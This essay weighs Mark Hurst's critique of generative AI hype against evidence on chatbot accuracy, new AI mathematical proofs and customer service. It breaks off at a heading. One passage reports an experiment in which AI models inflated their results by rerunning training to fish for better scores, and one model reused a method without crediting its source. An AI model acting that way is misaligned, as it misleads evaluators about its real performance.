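# Mark Hurst's critique of generative AI hype and tech-industry marketing claims

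## Who is Mark Hurst, and why does Hurst compare AI with earlier technology fads?

Mark Hurst is a New York consultant, writer and radio host who persistently criticizes generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large collections of examples. He runs Creative Good, a firm that advises companies on how customers experience their products, and hosts Techtonic, a weekly talk show about technology on the New Jersey radio station WFMU. Since early 2023 he has argued that the public case for ChatGPT and similar systems is largely hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract attention, customers or investment. He thinks the gains go to large technology companies and their investors, while the public has heard very little about how the products will benefit them. In an early version of this argument, he compared AI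 with two earlier fads, Twitter and the blockchain.

### Background and commercial interests

Hurst's criticism predates ChatGPT and grew out of his work in the technology industry. According to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*, he holds two computer science degrees from MIT, founded the firm in 1997 and has advised clients in media, healthcare, finance and online retail. In an interview on the podcast Minter Dialogue, he recalled leaving the MIT Media Lab in the mid-1990s with high hopes for the web, which he saw as an escape from Microsoft's dominance and from software that was miserable to use. He put the word "good" in the firm's name as a deliberately low bar in an industry that preferred "world changing". He said that over three decades he had watched "wave after wave" of technology arrive with great promises and then disappoint, almost always because its makers had not built it to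 benefit its users.

Hurst set out his remedy in *Customers Included*, a 2013 book written with his colleague Phil Terry. In the interview *Deliver great customer experience by including your customers* (2013), he explained that a company should observe customers directly, discover their most important unmet needs, and then build agreement across the organisation to meet those needs. He told Minter Dialogue that "what do you want?" is the worst question a researcher can ask a customer, since customers are not designers, but that they can show better than anyone how they get through a task and where it goes wrong. The book's cautionary cases include Netflix, which raised its monthly price by 60% without warning in July 2011. Hurst asks only that customers have some place in the decision, because he thinks executives who also answer to shareholders cannot make everything revolve around the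 customer. He uses the word "customer" broadly, for patients, students and citizens as well as buyers.

When Hurst wrote the book, he thought companies failed their customers through neglect. He told the same podcast that a couple of years later the largest companies discovered they could make more short-term profit by manipulating customers than by ignoring them, and that this was why he started Techtonic in 2017. The show is volunteer work, and the National Federation of Community Broadcasters lists it as running on more than 40 stations. Hurst therefore criticizes AI both as a product researcher who asks what a thing is for and as a campaigner who is suspicious about who profits from it.

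Hurst also has something to sell. *Announcing the Creative Good community* (Hurst, 2021) offered paid membership at $60 for six months or $100 for a year, and particularly invited people who feel that "Big Tech" (his name for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple) has too much power. Creative Good's newsletter is free, but its sign-up page states that the firm makes money when readers become members. Hurst also sells consulting, workshops and a subscription to-do list, Good Todo, which Creative Good advertises as one "that doesn't track you". In 2026 he revived his Gel conference, which he promoted in *Maybe we should all go offline* as a gathering of people resisting "AI hegemony". Distrust of large technology companies is therefore part of what his members pay for, and as a consultant who sells customer research, he has a reason to find that products fail for lack of it. These interests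 don't make him wrong. The sums are tiny beside those at stake for Microsoft, and he was attacking the same companies well before chatbots were a subject. But Hurst discounts the enthusiasm of interested parties, and readers may fairly apply the same rule to him.

### ChatGPT and the missing customer

ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM). The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. ChatGPT picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities by training on enormous quantities of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually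 came next would have received a slightly higher probability. (Formally, training reduces the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens).) Further training, on model answers and people's ratings of answers, turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions.

Castor and Gerard (2023), two critics of the cryptocurrency business, called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". That is a fair enough description of how it produces words, but it leaves open how much a model has to learn to predict them well. The basic process doesn't check sentences against the world, which helps explain why a model can produce fluent falsehoods, a well-known fault that engineers call hallucination. Scientific American described a case in which GPT falsely stated that a California law professor had sexually harassed a student, and it cited a nonexistent news article as evidence.

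Hurst's main objection was that he had not seen anyone explain why customers should want ChatGPT. *Where are the customers’ chats?* (Hurst, 2023) takes its title from Fred Schwed's 1940 book about Wall Street, in which a visitor to Manhattan is shown the bankers' and brokers' yachts and asks where the customers' yachts are. Hurst wrote in February 2023 that coverage of ChatGPT focused on what it meant inside the corporation, with fatter margins for executives and lost jobs for writers and researchers. He anticipated the reply that customers never know what they want until they have it, and answered that the iPhone was as disruptive as any product, yet users needed "about a minute" to see that it gave them a better address book and better voice mail.

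Three weeks later he had a partial answer to his own question. In *ChatGPT's dangers are starting to show*, Hurst (2023) called OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4, a newer model, "an impressive feat", provided the company was telling the truth. The model had calculated a tax liability from the tax code and turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working web page. A member of his forum had also suggested that a chatbot might be better than a search engine at naming a constellation from a photograph. From this Hurst derived the rule that a chatbot may be worth using when a search engine would struggle with the question, the user can easily check the answer by other means, and a wrong answer does no particular harm. The rule is sensible, and by proposing it Hurst already concedes that the missing "why" might be found.

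By the standard of *Customers Included*, Hurst needed to sit with people and watch them use ChatGPT to learn whether it met a need. In the February column, when the product was three months old, he instead relied on press coverage and what people had told him. He described no observed user, and he does not address this gap. He established that ChatGPT's promoters had not made the case for customers. That is a real criticism of the promoters, but how customers actually used chatbots is a question for later data.

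### From "Twitter plus" to "AI plus"

Hurst (2023) compared AI with earlier fads in *AI plus whatever*, published on 24 March, a week after the GPT-4 column. He began with a journalistic formula he remembered from almost fifteen years earlier. Newspapers took an ordinary activity, added Twitter and announced that everything was about to change: Twitter plus dating, shopping, politics or even poetry. He could not understand why life was supposed to have become so exciting. Then Twitter began to use an algorithm to select what users saw, politics on the platform in particular turned sour, and the stories stopped.

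The blockchain came next. Mn Artists (2021) defines a blockchain as "a distributed and transparent permanent transaction ledger"; Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies use one to record who owns what. The press now paired the blockchain with real estate, banking, art and, once again, journalism. One well-known technology journalist announced that a column was itself an NFT, or non-fungible token. The glossary entry *Non-fungible tokens* defines these as uniquely identifiable digital representations of physical or digital items, and adds that the tokens are often not tied to the objects they represent, which many enthusiasts overlooked. The Mn Artists article is a mild example of the enthusiasm for combining art with the blockchain: it told artists that NFTs allowed "public proof of ownership" and brought them royalties on resale. Hurst had published two columns explaining NFTs by May 2021, so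 he was already sceptical during the blockchain fad.

Then cryptocurrency crashed, and the stories about the blockchain stopped too. Image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney drew some attention next, followed by the promise of chatbots in every part of life, which Hurst called "AI plus".

To explain the timing, Hurst quoted the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who found it suspicious that the excitement over ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion had arrived almost exactly six months after the cryptocurrency market crashed. According to Stross, the same hucksters were now chasing the venture capital and private equity money that the crash had driven out of cryptocurrency, and AI had become the new attraction "not because it works" but because it brought in panicky investors.

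The comparison has some merit. In *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, published on his site Pluralistic that same month, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2023) pointed out that some of the same people were promoting both. He noted that the bank Morgan Stanley had presented cryptocurrency as a massive growth opportunity in 2021 and 2022 and was now presenting AI as one worth $6 trillion. Hurst (2023) described a closer link in *Why customers don't want chat bots*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also behind a project that hoped to photograph everyone's irises with a metal sphere and paid participants in his own cryptocurrency.

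But Stross's explanation explains at most part of the AI boom. Microsoft first put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, before cryptocurrency's largest boom, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020. A crash in 2022 cannot account for either. Doctorow saw "massive incumbents", not displaced speculators, as the main force inflating the AI bubble. The crash may well explain why so many promoters and smaller investors moved to AI at once. Hurst offered the passage as one explanation of why the tools were getting so much attention, and it is a plausible one. But the timing is no evidence for Stross's further claim that the attention had nothing to do with whether the tools worked.

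### How far the comparison holds

Set out explicitly, the reasoning in the column runs roughly as follows.

1. The press promised that Twitter would improve nearly every activity, and it did not.
2. The press promised the same of the blockchain, and it did not either.
3. The press now promises the same of AI.
4. Therefore the promises made for AI deserve doubt.

Hurst does not claim that the promises in step 4 are false, though some of his sarcasm invites that reading. In the same column he grants that the tools show "a surprising range of abilities", and says he is not suggesting that the mania will fade out quietly and give way to some new fad. He adds that Twitter and cryptocurrency did change things, though not as their promoters had hoped. He objects to the "religious nature" of the claims, such as the announcement by Microsoft researchers of "sparks" of artificial general intelligence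 (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. He also says he is not criticising AI per se. He argues that social media works well enough on the decentralised network Mastodon or on WFMU's comment board, but goes bad when companies that put growth above everything else take it over. He expects the same of AI, because he sees the concentration of power as the root problem.

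The weaker conclusion, that hype does not prove a technology important, is sound, but the stronger one, that AI will go the way of the NFT, does not follow. The odds that a technology will deliver, given the hype, equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of such hype if it will deliver and divided by the probability of such hype if it will not. Twitter and the blockchain show that hype is likely even when a technology will not deliver. It is also likely when a technology will deliver. Newspapers attached the web to every activity in the 1990s, and did much the same with the smartphone, whose benefits Hurst himself thinks were obvious. If journalists write "plus" stories about successes and failures alike, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, and the stories should not change anyone's estimate of whether AI will deliver. That is a good reason to demand other evidence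 from anyone who cites the excitement as proof of importance, but it does not suggest that AI will fail. Hurst chose two cases that had disappointed him, and a list of past fads will always leave out the technologies that succeeded.

AI resembles blockchain in some ways, including the use of a fashionable label to sell whatever lies underneath. Doctorow recalled the Long Island Iced Tea company, which renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp. in 2017 and saw its shares soar, though it announced no specific use of a blockchain. "AI" is easy to use this way because the term is so loose. Castor and Gerard observed that it covers Siri, Google Translate and language models, which in their view have nothing in common except the marketing label. Hurst took up the same point in a June 2025 column that Creative Good lists as "Let's call AI something else". Both technologies also attracted feverish investment.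 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, counted "pilot purgatory", in which corporate trials never grow into regular use, among the symptoms of the present boom.

AI differs from cryptocurrencies and NFTs in how users get value from it. Most people who bought a cryptocurrency or an NFT as an investment could gain only if somebody later paid more for it. A chatbot's answer is immediately useful or useless to the person who asked, whatever anyone else believes about the technology. A user can check whether the web page in the GPT-4 demonstration works or whether Hurst's constellation is right. This makes claims about AI much easier to test than claims about the blockchain were, though the results go out of date quickly. Doctorow's March essay cited the Princeton researcher Matthew Salganik, who had tried using ChatGPT to help peer-review a colleague's paper and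 found it no help at all. That was a fair trial of an early 2023 chatbot, but we can learn almost nothing from it about later ones.

The two booms may also differ in what they leave behind. Doctorow (2023) wrote in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* that AI was a bubble, and full of fraud, but that something of value might survive it. He compared it to WorldCom, the telecommunications company whose fraud helped set off a boom in fibre-optic cable, much of which is still in use. Cryptocurrency, he thought, had left behind a few programmers trained in a secure programming language and a lot of bad digital art. The cable comparison is imperfect, since AI chips lose their value far sooner than fibre does. Still, it shows that whether investors are overpaying is a separate question from whether the product works, and "AI plus" conflates the two. Lichtenberg's comparison with the dot-com bubble is much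 less damning than one with the blockchain, because people kept using the web after the crash ruined a great many shareholders.

The history of "plus" stories also doesn't help us judge the boldest claim Hurst mocks, which is that AI can think. Promoters said Twitter would remake politics and the blockchain would remake banking, but they never claimed that either technology could think.

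## Does Hurst think chatbots are intelligent, and how has that view held up?

Hurst thinks a chatbot is a machine that rearranges other people's writing, and that anyone who sees a mind in it has misunderstood the technology. He made three claims at different times, without defining intelligence: that chatbots rework what they have taken in into text that may be false, that a chatbot's apparent personality only reflects its training text, and that "AI" is a marketing term. The claims are independent of one another, and some have held up much better than others since 2023.

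### The Play-Doh extruder

Hurst published his first column on ChatGPT on 13 January 2023, six weeks after its release. He objected that it gives the user one answer, which may or may not be true, instead of leading the user to several sources to study. Four weeks later, in *AI is creating the Play-Doh internet*, Hurst (2023) extended the complaint to all generators of text, images and music, comparing them to the toy extruder that squeezes modelling clay into tubes. He argued that OpenAI had put in Wikipedia, books and articles, and that nobody could trace the origins of the resulting answers or vouch for their accuracy. The following week, in *Sassy AIs are not the problem*, Hurst (2023) wrote more bluntly that chatbots were "merely regurgitating" what they had ingested.

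Hurst had listened to the kind of AI output he was criticising. In *Our AI-generated future*, a Techtonic episode about "AI-extruded text and music", Hurst (2023) played excerpts from "Nothing Forever", an automated imitation of the sitcom Seinfeld, and music from Google's MusicLM. He thought the sung words were nonsense but much clearer than the fuzzy Elvis imitation he had played on the show in 2020, and he conceded that the technology was advancing. In *Ken Freedman and Mark Hurst listen to AI*, Hurst (2025) again played AI output, this time with WFMU's station manager. They played generated songs and a generated podcast about the station, and reviewed "the latest in online slop".

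Hurst drew support from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had called ChatGPT "a blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". A JPEG saves space by discarding some of an image's detail, and Chiang asked what use a blurred copy was to people who still had the original. Hurst asked why anyone should squeeze the life out of the internet "when we have everything we need already".

The extruder analogy contains two criticisms, that the output may be false and that it adds nothing new. Either can apply without the other, since a photocopier is accurate even though it adds nothing, and a liar can invent something original.

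### Are the answers still unreliable?

They are, because leading models still often guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining to answer, out of those it did not answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

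Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of questions it answered falsely out of those it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would give about 24 false answers and decline 16 times, while one with a rate of 10% would give about 4 false answers and decline 36 times. The questions are probably harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy to show differences between models. Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all the models tested.

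Hurst's warning that an answer may or may not be true therefore still applies to one of the best models on the market, almost four years after he gave it. But the spread between 4% and 59% shows that developers can build a model that "extrudes" text and still usually declines questions it cannot answer, rather than bluffing. They may have too little reason to do so, because accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score in the firm's overall ranking and avoiding hallucination for only 5%. Astra ranked second overall despite its 59%. This is a criticism of companies and their incentives, Hurst's usual targets, more than of the machine.

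His complaint about sources holds up less well today. In October 2024, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, with links to sources, and its main competitors offer the same. Users can now get several sources, although they have little reason to open the links after reading a confident answer.

### New proofs and the word "merely"

Anthropic's model Claude has settled the invariant subspace problem, a mathematical question whose answer nobody had written down. A system that can only return blurred copies of existing text could not have done this. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic released it as a five-page paper on 2 December.

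The problem concerns spaces such as ℓ², which consists of the infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared magnitudes have a finite sum. A bounded linear operator *T* on this space never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. A closed subspace is invariant if *T* sends every vector in it to a vector in it. The zero vector alone and the whole space are always invariant, and the question is whether every *T* must have another closed invariant subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (two or more), the answer is yes, because *T* always has an eigenvector *v*, for which *Tv* = λ*v*, so the line through *v* is invariant. Claude constructed an operator on ℓ² that has no such additional subspace. For any nonzero vector *x*, linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space.

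Claude did rework some existing material. While working on the proof, it drew on a construction from an OpenAI result of the month before, which Anthropic's paper credits. OpenAI's result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which are those that every operator commuting with *T* leaves invariant. Its construction assembled an operator from blocks and separated the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. But the range of any such projection is itself an invariant subspace, so an operator built this way cannot be a counterexample to the harder problem. Claude replaced that step by coupling copies of the same block through small perturbations. The answer was not elsewhere in the literature either, and imitating two earlier attempts would have produced the wrong one. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that every such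 operator does have a nontrivial invariant subspace, then withdrew it when a gap appeared, and Per Enflo posted a paper in 2023 with the same conclusion.

Others can check Anthropic's result because the company also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. This guarantees the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to check that it matches the original problem. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), outside auditors confirmed that it does, and they also rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checkers.

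Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, in November 2026, and that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean have passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Hurst's warning about text that reads well but may be false does not describe this version, which is unreadable but reaches a true conclusion.

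Claude learned its mathematics from human writing, so a defender of Hurst could reply that all of this is still recombination. But human mathematicians also learn from earlier writing and borrow constructions from one another, and if "regurgitating" includes discovering a theorem that nobody knew, it is no longer a criticism. A better defence is that Hurst was describing the ChatGPT of February 2023, not a research model of late 2026. Since then, developers have also trained models by rewarding correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, which the Play-Doh analogy does not account for. "Merely regurgitating" was an understandable description of the early product, but it is wrong as a general account of what these systems can do.

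AI models can still fail badly at original work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

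Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included SDPO, scored higher by partly reconstructing the method, but did not mention where the idea came from. This closely resembles Hurst's picture of extruded material from undisclosed sources.

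This was one task with one human method as the standard, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Still, Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof however persuasive it looks, whereas a lucky run in a training experiment can pass for a discovery until somebody repeats it. The models' originality has probably been most useful where an automatic check could reject their mistakes. Elsewhere a person has to do the checking, which is close to Hurst's advice in March 2023 to use chatbots only for questions whose answers the user could easily verify.

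### Sydney and the funhouse mirror

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Such reports were awkward for Hurst, who had just described chatbots as producers of bland mush, and he raised the conflict himself. He adopted the explanation of John Herrman of New York magazine that the model had been trained on web pages and Reddit threads full of love, hostility and paranoia, and its output reflected them. Hurst called the result a funhouse mirror, which might be entertaining, "but let's not pretend that the mirror has come alive".

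This is a good explanation of where Sydney's words came from. Human writing contains many love letters and stories about menacing computers, and a model that continues a conversation plausibly will produce more of the same if the conversation leans that way. Sydney's declarations are therefore almost no evidence of feeling, because a text predictor would produce them whether or not it felt anything. This does not show that no such system could feel anything, and Hurst gives no argument for that stronger conclusion. He treats "machine" and "alive" as opposites.

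The proofs of 2026 do not support the claim that chatbots are sentient. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, while a proof is evidence that a system can solve a problem. Lean checks millions of lines of logic, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. Arguing from the Riemann hypothesis to sentience would require a further premise, that whatever can do original mathematics must also have experiences, and no theorem establishes this. A reader can therefore accept everything Claude has achieved and still agree with Hurst about the mirror.

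Hurst was more concerned with what happens to people who think a chatbot is alive. His example was Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, whose ads offered role-play and explicit pictures to men without girlfriends. When the company toned down the sexual content, users petitioned to have it back, and many said they felt lost or lonely. One wrote that their refuge had turned out to be artificial "not because it was an AI" but because people controlled it. Hurst concluded that confusing a machine with a living thing leaves users open to exploitation by the company that runs it, a worry he returned to in a later column on vulnerable users. The episode supports him, because a business decision took away something the users valued, and it made no difference to them whether the software was sentient.

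He concluded from this that talk of chatbots "coming alive" is at best "a sideshow" and at worst a useful distraction for the companies behind them. He was writing about sentience and took no position there on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which a system could do without feeling anything. The mirror analogy also fits less well when a system acts as well as talks. Whatever was happening inside the models, the agents in Epoch AI's experiment inflated their results, and researchers had to go through the submissions to find out.

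### "Sparks", SALAMI and the name "AI"

A month after the Sydney episode, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete form of AGI. Hurst wrote that the researchers "should stop sniffing their glue sticks". He quoted with approval the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". When Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates described AI as "the most revolutionary technology in decades", Hurst replied that Gates was "hardly an objective observer" and that Microsoft had invested heavily in AI's success.

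Both answers are about who was speaking. That is a fair reason to ask for outside tests, particularly since OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4 and Bubeck's group admitted that its approach was informal. But Hurst did not discuss any problem that GPT-4 had solved or failed to solve. A financial interest makes a claim less trustworthy without making it false. Anyone who relied only on the glue-stick example in 2023 would have been poorly prepared for the mathematical results of 2026.

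Two years later, Hurst opened Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) by saying that "AI" doesn't mean anything. He took the argument from *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom he interviewed on Techtonic that week. Bender and Hanna call AI "a marketing term" that does not refer to "a coherent set of technologies". They suggest putting imaginary scare quotes around it or replacing it with a phrase such as "mathy maths" or, for language models, "stochastic parrots". The latter comes from a paper Bender co-wrote and describes systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Hurst added that people use the term circularly, saying the magic word to get others excited about the magic word.

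Another substitute for "AI" in the book is SALAMI, short for "Systemic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". The Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli proposed the name in 2019 and asked whether SALAMI would develop consciousness or have emotions, and whether a person could fall in love with one. Hurst presents these questions as evidence that the same questions about AI are ridiculous.

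The joke works, but the argument does not. The questions sound absurd because salami is a sausage, and they would sound just as absurd if the answer were yes. A name doesn't change what a system can do, whether it was coined to impress people or to mock the system, so somebody has to test the system to find out.

Bender and Hanna's preferred word, "automation", has a similar problem. It suits their example, the blood-pressure monitor in a doctor's office, which takes over a rote task and frees the staff for more important work. Creative Good endorses the example, and Hurst adds that digital automation "can be positively helpful". But the word does not fit the invariant subspace proof well, because nobody had a routine that a machine could take over to find the counterexample.

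Hurst is right that the label "AI" is too broad. A proof by an unreleased research model is not evidence of what the assistant that a company has just added to its toolbar can do, even though both are called "AI", and sellers profit if buyers overlook the difference. The remedy is to test specific models, which sometimes shows that the marketing is exaggerated. LeMagIT describes how OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in September as the most intelligent model in its range, while two independent evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, saw no major advance. Besides the drop in hallucinations, the model did have strong results in programming, though its price also rose by 83%. Hurst ends his column by calling the promises made about AI "nothing but a con", which is also too broad, because a reader who knew only that would miss both the model's improvements and the exaggeration in its marketing.

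The software developer Simon Willison had already made the case for keeping the name "AI". In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) agrees that there are many good arguments against the term and says he has been uncomfortable with it himself. But he decided to follow common usage and spend his time explaining what the systems can do and how they work, instead of persuading people to call them something else. More accurate terms such as "large language model" had confused people because fewer of them knew what the words meant. Willison called this a personal decision and apologised for an earlier post that had dismissed the objectors. His reasons are practical, so they do not show that Bender and Hanna are wrong about where the term gets its appeal. But like Willison, Hurst has kept using the term. He wrote "AI" throughout the column that proposed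 to replace it, and in 2026 he invited people to a conference against "AI hegemony".

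## Do customers and workers get the benefits they were promised?

Customers get some benefits from AI, mainly from tools they choose and from human agents who use AI. Many workers say they get more done. Most companies that use AI have so far turned little of this into profit.

Hurst rates an experience by its utility, meaning and fun. When he asked in February 2023 where the customers' chats were, he could not find a case for ChatGPT on any of the three. He asked what remained for the user after the "parlor tricks" of limericks and song lyrics, and nobody he had spoken to could tell him. His standard is a good one because it is based on the user's experience instead of the company's margins, but he applied it harshly, since a limerick on demand is fun at least the first few times.

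He also expected the benefit to be obvious quickly, as it had been with the iPhone. But a chatbot's value is less obvious than that of a better address book, because it depends on what the user thinks of asking. Molly White, a well-known critic of cryptocurrency, got poor results from early tests and privately wrote the tools off as more or less useless. White writes in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* that after longer experiments they proved handy for finding a forgotten word, for proofreading and above all for programming. White still thinks the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, but warns that critics who dismiss AI outright lose readers who have found it useful.

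### The blocked credit card

Hurst's main example is customer service. In May 2023 Hurst quoted Sam Altman's remark that he expected "a lot of these jobs, honestly, to just go away". Later in the column, Hurst misstated this as an expectation that customer service itself would go away. Hurst replied that customer service is where customers most need people. A bank's app already shows customers their balance, so they contact the bank when they have a problem the app can't fix. Perhaps a credit card has stopped working, possibly because of a weird charge the day before, but something else also happened just before the purchase. A chatbot can answer routine questions, which customers didn't need it for, but can't help with complicated ones. The only good use of a chatbot in customer service that Hurst had seen was by a customer, Joshua Browder, who used one to cancel a New York Times subscription.

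The argument depends on customers mostly asking hard questions, but many ask fairly ordinary ones. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that returns, refunds, shipping fees and similar matters account for 56.5% of customer service chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, and that agents resolve them by relatively standard procedures.

Hurst borrows another argument from the writer Ed Zitron that would hold even if chatbots could answer every question. A bot bears no responsibility for what the company does, so the customer is stuck with rules that the company alone has set. That is a serious objection, but many human agents can't bend the rules either. Creative Good's *Customer service is broken* (2025) quotes the journalist Chris Colin on the weeks he spent dealing with Ford about a dangerous fault in a new car. He met scripted empathy and repeated transfers,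 and the line went dead as he was about to reach a manager. A fair comparison would include this kind of service as well as the capable person Hurst's example assumes.

Customers' views are more mixed than the title of Hurst's column, "Why customers don't want chat bots", suggests. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said their dealings with companies were easier when the companies used generative AI, but 87% called the option of reaching a human essential. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Just 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help, although 49% said they would have been willing to if the company had provided one. Gartner blames bad experiences for the gap, but the wording of the question suggests that it also arose because some companies had no chatbot to offer.

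The same customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT, which implies that roughly one in five did. According to Gartner, this share had nearly doubled in a year, while use of companies' own chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022. These figures are awkward for Hurst because they show customers seeking out a chatbot. They also fit his one exception fairly well, since the chatbot did not belong to the company the customers were dealing with.

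It is less clear that people want a human agent for its own sake. Ballard's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* reports that 61% of customers prefer a human agent, but 69% of those would switch to automated service if it could fully resolve their issue. That leaves about 19% of all customers who would want a person regardless. Ballard's employer, Verint, sells such automation, and the condition "fully resolve" assumes that the automation works, which Hurst doubted. Still, the answers suggest that most people who ask for a human do so because they expect the machine to fail.

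### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, came close to fulfilling Altman's forecast. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's new chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats in February 2024, and that the company expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. Klarna said that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The shorter time proves little, because a bot that takes the easier questions will finish sooner. Fewer repeat inquiries, if the figure is right, would benefit customers.

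In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring freelance customer service agents, and in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* Siemiatkowski promised that there would always be "a human if you want". Hurst had said much the same two years earlier. Klarna still kept the chatbot. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said that November that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. The chatbot had never taken over the whole job, since Klarna was still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents in May. Klarna ended up offering both a chatbot and access to a person, which is close to what most of Gartner's respondents asked for.

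Other companies have been more cautious about cutting staff. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities. The remark Hurst quoted included no date, so Altman may still turn out to be right.

### When the human agent has the AI

Companies can also give the AI to the support agent, so that the customer still talks to a person. Hurst's column did not consider this arrangement, but some of the best evidence for AI in customer service comes from it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as a large business-software company introduced an assistant in stages, so they could compare agents with and without it. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies, which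 the agent could edit or ignore. Agents who had it resolved 15% more issues per hour. They finished each chat faster, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them.

The less skilled agents gained most, resolving 30% more issues per hour, while the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found larger gains on moderately rare problems than on common ones, perhaps because agents already knew how to handle the common ones. If a problem was so rare that the system had too few examples of it, the system might offer no suggestion. So AI was especially useful to human agents answering some of the unusual questions that Hurst thought required a human. Customers were also politer to agents who used the AI and asked for a supervisor less often.

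A faster chat may still leave the customer's problem unsolved. Ni and colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, tested for this on Taobao, where customers reach a human agent only after trying a simpler chatbot. They gave randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Some agents didn't use it, so the researchers also estimated the effect of actual use, essentially by dividing the difference in results between agents with and without access by the difference in how often the two groups used the tool. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the assistant had no detectable effect on whether customers came back with the same issue within three days.

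Results got worse for the top fifth of agents, with lower ratings and more customers returning. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted good routines. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the conversation.

### AI by default

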